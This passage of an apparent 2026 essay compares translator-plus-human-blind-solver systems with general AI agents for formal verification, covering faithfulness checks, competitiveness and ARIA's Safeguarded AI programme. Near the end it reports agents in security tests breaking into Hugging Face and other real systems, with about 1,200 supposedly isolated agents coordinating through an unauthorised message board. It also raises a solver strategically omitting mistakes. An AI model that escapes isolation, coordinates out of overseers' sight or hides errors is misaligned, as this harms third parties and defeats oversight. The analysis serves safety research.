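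The solver can also try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. This catches the translation that made x a natural number with 3ˣ = 5. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes software that runs a similar check on rules for AI agents, looking for sets of rules that nothing could satisfy.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first posted in November 2025) gives an example from an Amazon service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's written policies. An airline's policy refused refunds to passengers who did not travel although their flight operated, then later listed exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The translator wrote both rules but did not make the second an exception to the first. When a test question described a passenger who had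 been denied boarding, the solver reported that the situation was impossible and named the two conflicting rules. The solver would have found no conflict if the translator had left out the exception altogether.

Version C passes both checks because it is true and its assumptions are consistent. But the solver could also test whether each assumption is needed by dropping them one at a time. C needs none of its three assumptions, because it holds for any set K and any function f. Version A becomes false if any one of them is dropped, and a capable solver could find the counterexamples. Textbooks sometimes include unnecessary assumptions, so finding one is a reason to ask the user rather than proof of a mistake.

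All these checks miss a translation that is true, consistent and substantial but about the wrong thing. A timetable that minimises journey times passes them even if the passengers mostly care about waiting times.

### Why a stronger prover exposes more mistakes

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, turn a prover's verdicts on valid steps and their altered copies into a lower bound on a translator's error rate. Let R be the share of valid steps whose translation the prover refutes, P the share of false steps whose translation it proves, and F the share of all inputs for which the translator produces nothing usable. The share of unfaithful translations is then at least

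½R + ½P + F.

With R = 4 per cent, P = 20 per cent and F = 6 per cent, at least 18 per cent are unfaithful.

A statement that the prover can't settle adds nothing to R or P. Suppose a translator turns 200 of 1,000 false claims into true statements. With the same translator, a prover that can prove half of those statements exposes 100 of the repairs, and one that can prove 90% exposes 180.

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether a request is valid. The method could still be used if the translator also translated a deliberately altered copy of each request. If the solver proved both versions, the translator would probably be repairing the requests it received. Even a perfect prover would not detect when translation had turned a true claim into a different true claim, which Cornish and colleagues call semantic drift.

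Mohammad and Sheikh try to detect such drift by testing what a translated statement implies and what implies it. A language model reads the original sentence, writes a set of probes, such as "a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a maximum", and predicts how each should relate to a faithful translation. Software puts the probes into Lean, and a prover tests the predictions. In a test with deliberately introduced errors, the method caught 89.6 per cent of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the faithful ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

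In tests of the method on real translations, 63 per cent of the false alarms arose because the prover had failed to settle something, so a stronger prover should remove many of them. A strong enough prover would also restore the method's theoretical guarantee. If the prover misses a fraction η of the implications it should find, the guaranteed chance of catching an error falls by k × η for k probes. With the 32 probes used and an estimated η of about 0.07, the loss is 2.24. This is greater than 1, the highest possible probability, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To keep the loss below one percentage point, the prover would have to miss fewer than about one implication in 3,000.

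### Comparing several translations

Another approach is to have k translators work separately and use the solver to check whether their versions are equivalent. Suppose each translator is wrong with probability e and their errors are independent. The chance that all k are wrong is eᵏ, or one in 1,000 when e = 0.1 and k = 3. If there are m equally likely mistakes, the chance that they all make the same one, and so agree on a wrong statement, is eᵏ / mᵏ⁻¹, or one in 100,000 when m = 10.

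However, translators often make the same errors. Suppose every translator makes the same mistake on 2 per cent of requests, such as omitting an unstated condition. If each translator is still wrong on 10 per cent of requests overall, its error rate on the other 98 per cent is about 8.2 per cent.

| Translators | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, with the trap | All right, independent errors | All right, with the trap |
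|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 81% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 73% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 59% | 64% |

With the trap, going from three translators to five hardly reduces the errors but leaves many more requests without an agreed translation. Using different kinds of translator would help more than adding copies of the same one.

Checking equivalence works better for specifications than for theorems. Two specifications are equivalent when they allow the same programs or plans, so the solver can look for a program or plan that only one of them allows. But a solver that can prove two theorems will count them as equivalent even if they mean different things, so a stronger solver makes the check worse for theorems. The probes have a similar weakness, since every true statement implies every true probe.

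The remedy is to compare the statements' assumptions and conclusions separately, leaving K and f open. On the machine whose speed must stay below a limit, for instance, C's conclusion holds but A's fails. Comparing them separately can raise false alarms, because two good translations may divide the same content differently between assumptions and conclusion.

A majority vote can also select the wrong translation. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) had a language model translate, ten times, a rule that all methods (entry points) of a certain kind of web service must keep logs. The translations fell into four groups of equivalent formulas. The largest group, with four translations, required every existing method to keep logs, so a service with no methods would pass. A group of three also required at least one method to exist. The smaller group was right because Amazon's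 cloud service treats the absence of logging as a violation.

Their own approach orders the formulas from strict to lenient and starts with the strictest. The solver works out exactly which extra cases the next formula would allow, in this example a service with no methods. A language model then decides whether those cases still satisfy the rule. If it decides they don't, the search stops at the stricter formula. Wrongly rejecting the extra cases does little harm, because someone who enforces a security rule would usually prefer it too strict to too lenient.

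The attempts disagreed on 20 of 64 security properties. On those 20, majority voting chose a formula that was too lenient five times, and the new method never did. When asked directly whether each formula was strict enough, the same language model chose one that was too lenient five times and rejected every candidate six times. The solver replaced a vague question with a precise one, but the language model still had to answer it.

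A larger test with 152 disputed statements went less well. Acar and Goldweber found three choices that were too lenient, but they inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged. In ten more cases, none of the attempts was strict enough. They count these cases as refusals, but the software does not check its starting formula, so it returned an inadequate formula each time. If these ten count as errors, at least 13 of the 152 choices (9 per cent) were unsafe.

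Some checks need only one translator. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a language model translate a rule into logic, translate the result back into English and then formalise that English again. A solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. For 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, a separate language model compared the English texts and found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning in the rules that failed the test as in those that passed.

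Version C would probably pass this test, because a plain English description of it translates back into Version C. Bastounis and colleagues pointed out that someone still has to compare that description with the request. Finding the faulty step also took a capable model. Repairs went well when Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the error and badly when GPT-5.2 did. Having Claude do only the diagnosis for GPT-5.2 solved most of the problem.

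Comparing translations can't supply a concept that all of them lack. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that uses differences between several translators' formulas to guide the translators towards a single version. The system was right on 96.4 per cent of one carefully filtered set of requirements and 100 per cent of another. On driving laws, its main difficulty was a gap in the vocabulary of basic facts it used to build formulas.

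### Testing a translation against examples

A solver can check a translation against specific cases, much as people check an equation by trying a few numbers. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) uses a law school admission question about a repair shop, in which Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty translation requires only that there be some type they don't both repair.

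The language model also writes a concrete example that the condition should allow (Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions) and one that it should forbid (both repair televisions). The solver finds that the faulty translation allows the forbidden example. The system then tries to repair the translation and marks an answer as verified only when every condition passes. Concrete examples are usually easier to write than general rules, so even a weak translator may get them right.

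They tested this with GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5, using the same solver and the same five sets of puzzles. With GPT-4, the system verified from 22 per cent of the answers on the law school questions to 75 per cent on the easiest set. Every verified answer was right once some faulty answer keys were corrected. With GPT-3.5, the system verified no answers on two sets and 1.5 to 16 per cent on the other three, but about 96 per cent of the verified answers were right.

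Raza and Milic-Frayling provide the most direct evidence on whether a solver can correct a weak translator. The checks made GPT-3.5's verified answers trustworthy, but there were too few of them for the model to be useful. Over all five sets, the system verified about 55 per cent of answers with GPT-4 and 7 per cent with GPT-3.5. Raza and Milic-Frayling saw no failures caused by the solver, so a stronger one would not have closed that gap. Both models are old, and a weak translator built today might do better than either.

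Some errors went undetected because they appeared in both the example and the translation. GPT-3.5 translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both, so the two matched. Another translation treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and neither of the model's examples distinguished the two.

### Asking the person to choose

A person can catch errors that the translator repeats in its own examples. The solver's job is then to find a case where the possible specifications disagree, and the translator only has to describe it.

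Suppose the translator has produced 1,000 candidate specifications. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number left, so ten answers are enough to narrow them to one. A million candidates would take only 20. This suits a weak translator, which doesn't have to identify the right specification as long as it includes it among the candidates.

The calculation assumes that the right specification is on the list, that there are questions that divide the list evenly, and that the person answers all of them correctly. If each answer is right 95 per cent of the time, all ten are right only about 60 per cent of the time. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 93 per cent, but only if the mistakes are careless slips, because someone who misunderstands a question will give the same wrong answer again.

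The first assumption is the most doubtful. If the translator does not account for night buses, a million specifications may all omit them. The questions will still narrow the list to one, and nothing in the procedure will show that the remaining specification is inadequate. An open question such as "Is anything missing?" would help, but the translator would then have to interpret the reply correctly.

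*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a system that asks multiple-choice questions to find the program a user wants. In one example, a user wants to blur every face in a photo collection except their own and supplies one edited photo. Several programs fit that photo, including one that blurs everyone who is not smiling. Socrates describes an imaginary photo on which the programs disagree and asks who should stay unblurred. It looks for a question that leaves as few programs as possible even if the user picks the answer that the most programs share. If each question had four equally likely answers, five questions would be enough to identify one program among 1,000.

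Socrates found the intended program in every test, while earlier methods failed on up to 36 per cent of them. Users also answered its questions 38 per cent more accurately than questions that asked them to label examples. But the tests involved small programs for editing images and tables, and Barnaby and colleagues assume that the intended program is among the candidates. It is also much easier for a resident to say whether a face should be blurred than whether a proposed street would be pleasant to live on.

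### Declining when the checks disagree

When the checks disagree and nobody is available to decide, the system can withhold its answer. An and colleagues measured what is lost by doing this in Amazon's service, where three language models translate each of a chatbot's answers and a solver compares the versions. By default, the service gives a verdict on a claim only if all three support it. The researchers ran 563 test cases three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Two thirds of the answers checked were valid.

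| Rule for accepting a translation | Valid answers approved | Invalid answers approved | Share of valid answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Two of three must agree | 191 | 14 | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| All three must agree | 169 | 10 | 14.9% | 5.6% |

An and colleagues report that soundness, as they define it, rose from 98.4 to 99.4 per cent. But that measure counts wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, so a service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. The last column matters more to a customer who has received an approval. Requiring agreement cut wrong approvals by nearly two thirds, but it also cut correct ones by almost half, and one approval in 18 was still wrong.

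The errors would have fallen much faster if they had been independent. One likely reason they were not is that all three translations relied on the same formal version of the policy, which a language model had written and nobody had checked. When people spent several hours correcting one airline's policy, the service's correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. About two thirds of those test questions may have influenced the corrections, so the improvement could be smaller on new questions.

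The systems that combine checks with refusal give the following results.

| System | Share of cases answered | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raza and Milic-Frayling, GPT-4 | 55% | None found |
| Raza and Milic-Frayling, GPT-3.5 | 7% | About 4% |
| An and colleagues, one translation | 20% approved | 7.8% |
| An and colleagues, all three agree | 11% approved | 5.6% |
| Acar and Goldweber, if the ten inadequate formulas count as refusals | 93% | At least 2% |

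The tasks differ too much to rank the rows against each other, and the table omits some verdicts that Amazon's service returns, such as "invalid". But two pairs of rows share a task. In one pair, a stricter rule led to fewer wrong approvals but also fewer answers, while in the other, a better translator led to more answers and fewer errors.

Refusals can also be useful if they lead to another attempt. When Amazon's service withheld approval, a language model revised the chatbot's answer using the solver's explanation. On six companies' policies, the share of answers approved rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds. But the same service checked the revisions, so some of the gain may have come from answers that were easier to approve but less helpful. When translations of an answer differed in meaning, revision succeeded only a quarter of the time, and correcting the formal policy worked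 better.

### What the solver cannot supply

A human-blind solver cannot add information about what the person wants. Let W be the person's wish, F everything formal that the translator sends, and S what the solver returns. Since S depends on W only through F, information theory gives

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; F),

where I(W; S) is the number of bits that the solver's output carries about the wish. Three translations may carry more bits than one, and a strong solver can extract more from them by comparing them. A solver that knew about people could also guess at what was missing from what people usually want. A human-blind solver has no basis for such a guess, so the missing bits in Shah's counting argument have to come from the translator or the person.

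Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, makes a similar distinction in software, comparing a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state what an engine should do, but no formula describes a good seat. Solver-based checks should therefore help most with requests that, like an engine, can be specified formally, which are also the requests a modest translator is most likely to state correctly.

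Asking people for the missing information again raises the worry about ZFCbot, that a solver trained on people's requests would learn about the people. Ten answers reveal little about one person, but a solver that learned from ten answers from each of a million people would gain up to ten million bits about human preferences.

Designers can reduce this leak by freezing the solver, so that it retains nothing from one request to the next, and by withholding the person's answers from it. For 1,000 candidates, the solver could prepare the whole tree of questions in advance, which would have 999 questions because each one splits a group in two. Ordinary software could then follow the person's answers through the tree. A solver with enough computing power could even solve all 1,000 specifications without receiving the person's choice. It would still receive the candidates, which contain information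 from the translator about what people might want.

Strategic silence is a danger here, as it was for the boxed AI. A proof assistant can confirm a refutation, but it cannot detect whether a solver with its own aims has deliberately left out a mistake that serves them. Designers could use a separate, simpler solver for the checks, but it would miss the flaws that only a very strong solver can find.

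## Whether the pair can compete with general agents

A general agent could use the same solver and run the same checks. It could also write any formal statement that a weak translator would, and it would usually write a better one because it understands people and the world better. Customers would then seem to have no reason to choose the pair, however strong its solver became.

But this argument shows only that the agent would give better answers. The pair could still win if it were cheaper, if customers trusted it with jobs they would not give an agent, or if the law barred agents from some kinds of work. It could also win on tasks that are already stated formally, where better translation would not help. The owner of the best solver could refuse to let agents use it, but would lose sales by doing so.

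### What the pair has to save

Let p be the chance that the pair both states a task faithfully and reads the answer back correctly, and let a be the same chance for the agent. If both use a solver that succeeds with probability s on a task worth v, the agent's better translation is worth v × s × (a − p) per request. Let d be the extra cost of using the agent, including the average damage it does by misbehaving. The pair is the better choice when

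d > v × s × (a − p).

Suppose each task is worth £1,000, the solver succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the agent costs £20 more to run. Suppose also that only agents break into other people's computers, and that each break-in costs £10 million. The table uses the chances for the weak and the better translator from the earlier example with three kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Pair's chance | Agent's chance | Value of the agent's better translation | Break-in rate at which the pair breaks even |
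|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already formal | 1 | 1 | £0 | Pair wins without any |
| Easy to state | 0.9 | 0.95 | £45 | One in 400,000 requests |
| Hard to state | 0.2 | 0.5 | £270 | One in 40,000 requests |

On hard-to-state tasks, even after counting its £20 saving, the pair is £250 per request worse off than the agent. A £10 million break-in once every 40,000 requests would cost the same on average. If acting on a wrong answer also cost £1,000, and the solver answered flawed statements as often as faithful ones, the agent's advantage from better translation would double.

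The pair competes less well if the general agent is good enough at formal problems not to need the human-blind solver. The solver's owner then has to recover its development cost from the pair alone. If the solver cost £500 million to develop and saved £20 a request, that would take 25 million requests. Companies that make general agents can spread the cost of a model over all its uses.

### Whether developers can give up competitiveness

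A safe design does little good if nobody uses it, so Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judges each proposal partly by its "performance competitiveness", meaning whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. One of the proposals, STEM AI, closely resembles a human-blind solver without a translator. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else.

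Hubinger considers performance competitiveness one of STEM AI's biggest difficulties, because being limited to technical problems could greatly reduce its uses. But he also thinks the economic gains from solving problems like protein folding "could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI". STEM AI might be a perfectly good substitute for someone who wants AI mainly for those gains.

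His more serious objection is that STEM AI could not help make later AI systems safe, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them, and STEM AI's own safety depends on not doing that. It could even produce technology that helps others build dangerous AI. A translator-solver pair might do slightly better, since researchers could ask it to prove theorems about AI programs, but they would first have to work out which theorems to prove.

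Hubinger also considers "training competitiveness", which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. He expected the answer for STEM AI to depend on how hard technical problems are for machines compared with fields such as language. The results of 2026 are evidence against STEM AI's training competitiveness, because models trained on human language reached the frontier of research mathematics.

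Shah had drawn a stronger conclusion in his 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. He thought developers could probably build AI without human models, but that this made strategic sense only if they could accept being less competitive. He thought that might be possible if countries and companies coordinated very closely, or if one developer made a sudden leap ahead and used its AI to secure the world before anyone caught up. In the second case, the AI would have to work without considering how society would respond to its actions, so people would have to supply the plan and the AI would contribute some narrow power, such as a new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly hard, though he admitted he was relying only on intuition.

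Events in 2026 made both routes look less likely. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began its attempt on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and its agents had a proof four days later. A lead that a rival can close in days would not give anyone time to secure the world, although rivals may be able to catch up unusually quickly in mathematics. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a related safety scheme has become less likely.

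Even if Shah's argument is correct, the pair could have a few profitable uses. But if general agents do everything else, the dangers the pair was meant to avoid will still exist.

### Which systems did the formal work of 2026

Four formal results from 2026 show what the pair would have to compete with.

| Result | System | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | A startup's research system running an unreleased Anthropic model | Full proof on the third day | Built the system, chose the problem and reviewed the paper |
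| Fermat's Last Theorem, formalised | Dozens of agents running a general Anthropic model | 11 days | Wrote the one-line goal and occasionally set priorities |
| Classification of finite simple groups, formalised | Dozens of agents at Axiom Math | 24 days | Directed the agents |
| Navier-Stokes problem | About 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model, then GPT-6 Astra for Lean | 88 hours, then 17 hours | Chose versions of the problem, moved agents between problems and pooled their ideas |

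The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is an example of a problem that needed no new translation. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer. Earlier researchers had shown that after T looks, the quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that whenever such a polynomial varies much, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read that bit, find the next influential one, and repeat until the polynomial hardly varied.

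This turned a question about quantum computers into one about polynomials. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that some of the people who worked on the polynomial question barely cared about quantum computing. A solver that knew nothing about physics or people could have worked on it too.

However, the successful solver did know about people. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that the startup, Physical Superintelligence, ran its own research system with an unreleased Anthropic model, which Aaronson identifies as a version of Claude. He does not know how much the startup's software added to the model. According to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof. David Turturean, who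 developed the system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it.

Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem took much more translation, because Anthropic's agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof and had to put a large body of modern number theory into Lean. The agents used a "general-purpose internal research model" about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others.

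Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics or Lean beyond the statement of the theorem, and agents wrote all the other statements. Before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones. The agents also drew on what they had learned from human writing. At one step, Claude recalled that the prime 5 needed special care, worked out why, and showed that it caused no trouble. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician had a five-year grant to do the same formalisation.

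A weak translator could hardly have written those intermediate statements. But a much stronger solver might not have needed them, because it could have looked for its own proof of the one-line theorem. The translator would then only have had to copy a line from Mathlib.

It is less clear what kind of model Axiom Math used. The company announced in October 2026 that its agents had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. In May, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) described the company's tool, AxiomProver. Researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof. AxiomProver ranked first on Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, with 264 problems solved. Entrants submit their own solutions, so the ranking does not control for time or computing power.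 It still suggests that companies specialising in proof can compete with makers of general models, but AxiomProver is not human-blind, because it reads problems in ordinary language.

OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof involved more human direction than its speed suggests. The official problem has four versions. Proving either of the first two would show that fluid motion always stays smooth, and proving either of the others would show that it can break down. Staff assigned these versions to separate groups of agents. They also had agents try easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier-Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding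 agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

In a pair, deciding what to ask next is part of the translator's job, but here people did it. OpenAI's division of labour also resembled a pair because its strongest model found the proof and a weaker one, GPT-6 Astra, put it into Lean. But GPT-6 Astra had a full written proof to work from, and it is much stronger than the weak translator safety researchers have in mind.

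The costs are only partly known. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier-Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. That is $50 per million tokens, so the 130 billion tokens for Navier-Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, and the six billion tokens for Fermat would cost $300,000. These token-based estimates are rough, because neither company used GPT-6 Astra for most of the work and the estimates leave out the text the agents read.

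A human-blind solver might be cheaper, but none works near the front of research mathematics, so the costs can't be compared there. Human-blind solvers are still very useful in narrower work. For example, the programs that schedule power plants contain no data about people, and general models are not replacing them. But general agents can call these programs too, so the programs don't give the pair an advantage.

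### What agents cost when they misbehave

The pair looks better when the comparison includes the damage agents can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

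The legal costs are still uncertain. In November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A solver that receives a formal problem and returns a formal answer does not need an internet connection. Customers could also disconnect a general agent, but the incidents show that isolation can fail. A human-blind solver would be less dangerous if its isolation failed, because it would know less about the people and organisations it might attack. The translator would still need monitoring, but its makers could limit it to exchanging messages with the user and the solver.

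Even so, the known incidents may be too rare to change what customers buy. Suppose agents cause 20 break-ins in 200 million requests, or one in ten million. Each break-in would then have to cost £2.5 billion for the pair to break even on hard-to-state tasks, or £250 million on easy-to-state ones. Customers may ignore even the actual cost, since the victim is usually somebody else. Hugging Face, for example, was not a paying user of OpenAI's agents. The pair would gain if courts or insurers made users of agents pay for such damage. Safety researchers worry most about a catastrophe, which could cost far more than £2.5 billion, but few customers would pay extra to reduce that risk unless the law required them to.

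### General agents also miss what matters

The break-even point depends just as much on how well agents understand requests. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published the results of testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

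So poor framing limits general agents too. If the agent in the earlier example handled 30 per cent of hard-to-state tasks correctly instead of 50 per cent, its better translation would be worth £90 a request, not £270. With the £20 saving, the pair would break even at about one break-in per 143,000 requests. But Epoch AI did not test weak translators on the same work, and they would probably do worse. Strong models also differed widely, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two do about equally well on Epoch AI's index of standard tests. A customer with a vague request therefore has good reason to pay for the model that frames it best.

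### Customers who want proof

Verified software seems the most promising market for the pair, because customers want a formal guarantee and experts can often write the specification. Ammann argues that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. A programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, showed that verification can keep out attackers. Its testers attacked real systems, including a manned helicopter, that were built with verified components such as seL4, and the components withstood the attacks.

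But these customers want a proof, and they can use a proof assistant to check one from an untrusted general agent just as they would one from an untrusted blind solver. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert finds Claude Code, a general coding agent, surprisingly good at working with a proof assistant, though it still needs a "project manager" to guide it through a whole project. A useful subscription cost about $20 a month, and one that included one of the best models cost perhaps $100. A specialised solver would have to be very cheap or much stronger to compete.

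Developers of general models are also supplying formal proofs with their own results. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes that such proofs were extremely tedious to produce until very recently. The pair has lost most of its advantage on tasks where trust depends only on a valid proof.

The translator and solver may have more of an advantage with confidential work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using Codex in their research on fluid equations before OpenAI announced its proof. OpenAI said that nobody had looked at their data to solve the problem and that its approach was different, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A solver frozen after training could not learn from a customer's unpublished work in this way.

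A developer could also freeze a general model, or promise not to train it on a customer's data. Axios notes that OpenAI already leaves business customers' data out of training by default. Confidentiality therefore doesn't require human-blindness. A customer that doesn't trust the promise could run a small translator and a solver on its own computers, but it could also run a downloadable general model there.

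### How ARIA's programme has fared

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put a related design into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. It planned to have powerful AI systems work through a "gatekeeper" that would check their output against formal models and specifications. ARIA hoped to use gatekeepers in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the public only through them. The design needed people to translate real problems into formal ones, though it did not require a human-blind solver.

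In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million competition for an organisation to develop the specialised machine learning, and moved the money to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help, and that it would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

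ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy and supply chains. The round was meant to show a safer way to release AI than an open chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the idea that developers might avoid making high-risk AI openly available. ARIA shifted the programme mainly to cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

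These decisions are good evidence for the general agent's advantage, because they came from people who had a budget and a strong interest in the alternative. But ARIA still sees a use for formal guarantees. It expects general agents to produce the proofs and wants better tools for people to check them. ARIA also planned to release its tools freely so that the leading AI companies could train their models with them, which would make general agents better at the pair's speciality.

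The new plan puts much more weight on translation. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds ways to help people work out what they want, find hidden assumptions and settle disagreements about acceptable risk. This can take a lot of work. Before deciding where AI could help the supply of medicines, the team on one of the programme's earlier projects interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how it works.

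In August 2026, ARIA reorganised its research portfolio and made Mathematics for Safe AI, the broader research area that included the programme, part of a new area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to a note on the page for Dalrymple (2023), the document that first described the old area, its full remit continues and the change did not affect any active funding. ARIA had made larger changes earlier, when it gave up on building specialised AI and on its original physical applications.

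The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a call that closed in July 2026 and offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified security software. ARIA has since invited further proposals on a rolling basis. It expects to fund only a few projects. A separate group will attack each finished system. Teams must make AI central to producing machine-checked proofs, but they may use general models.
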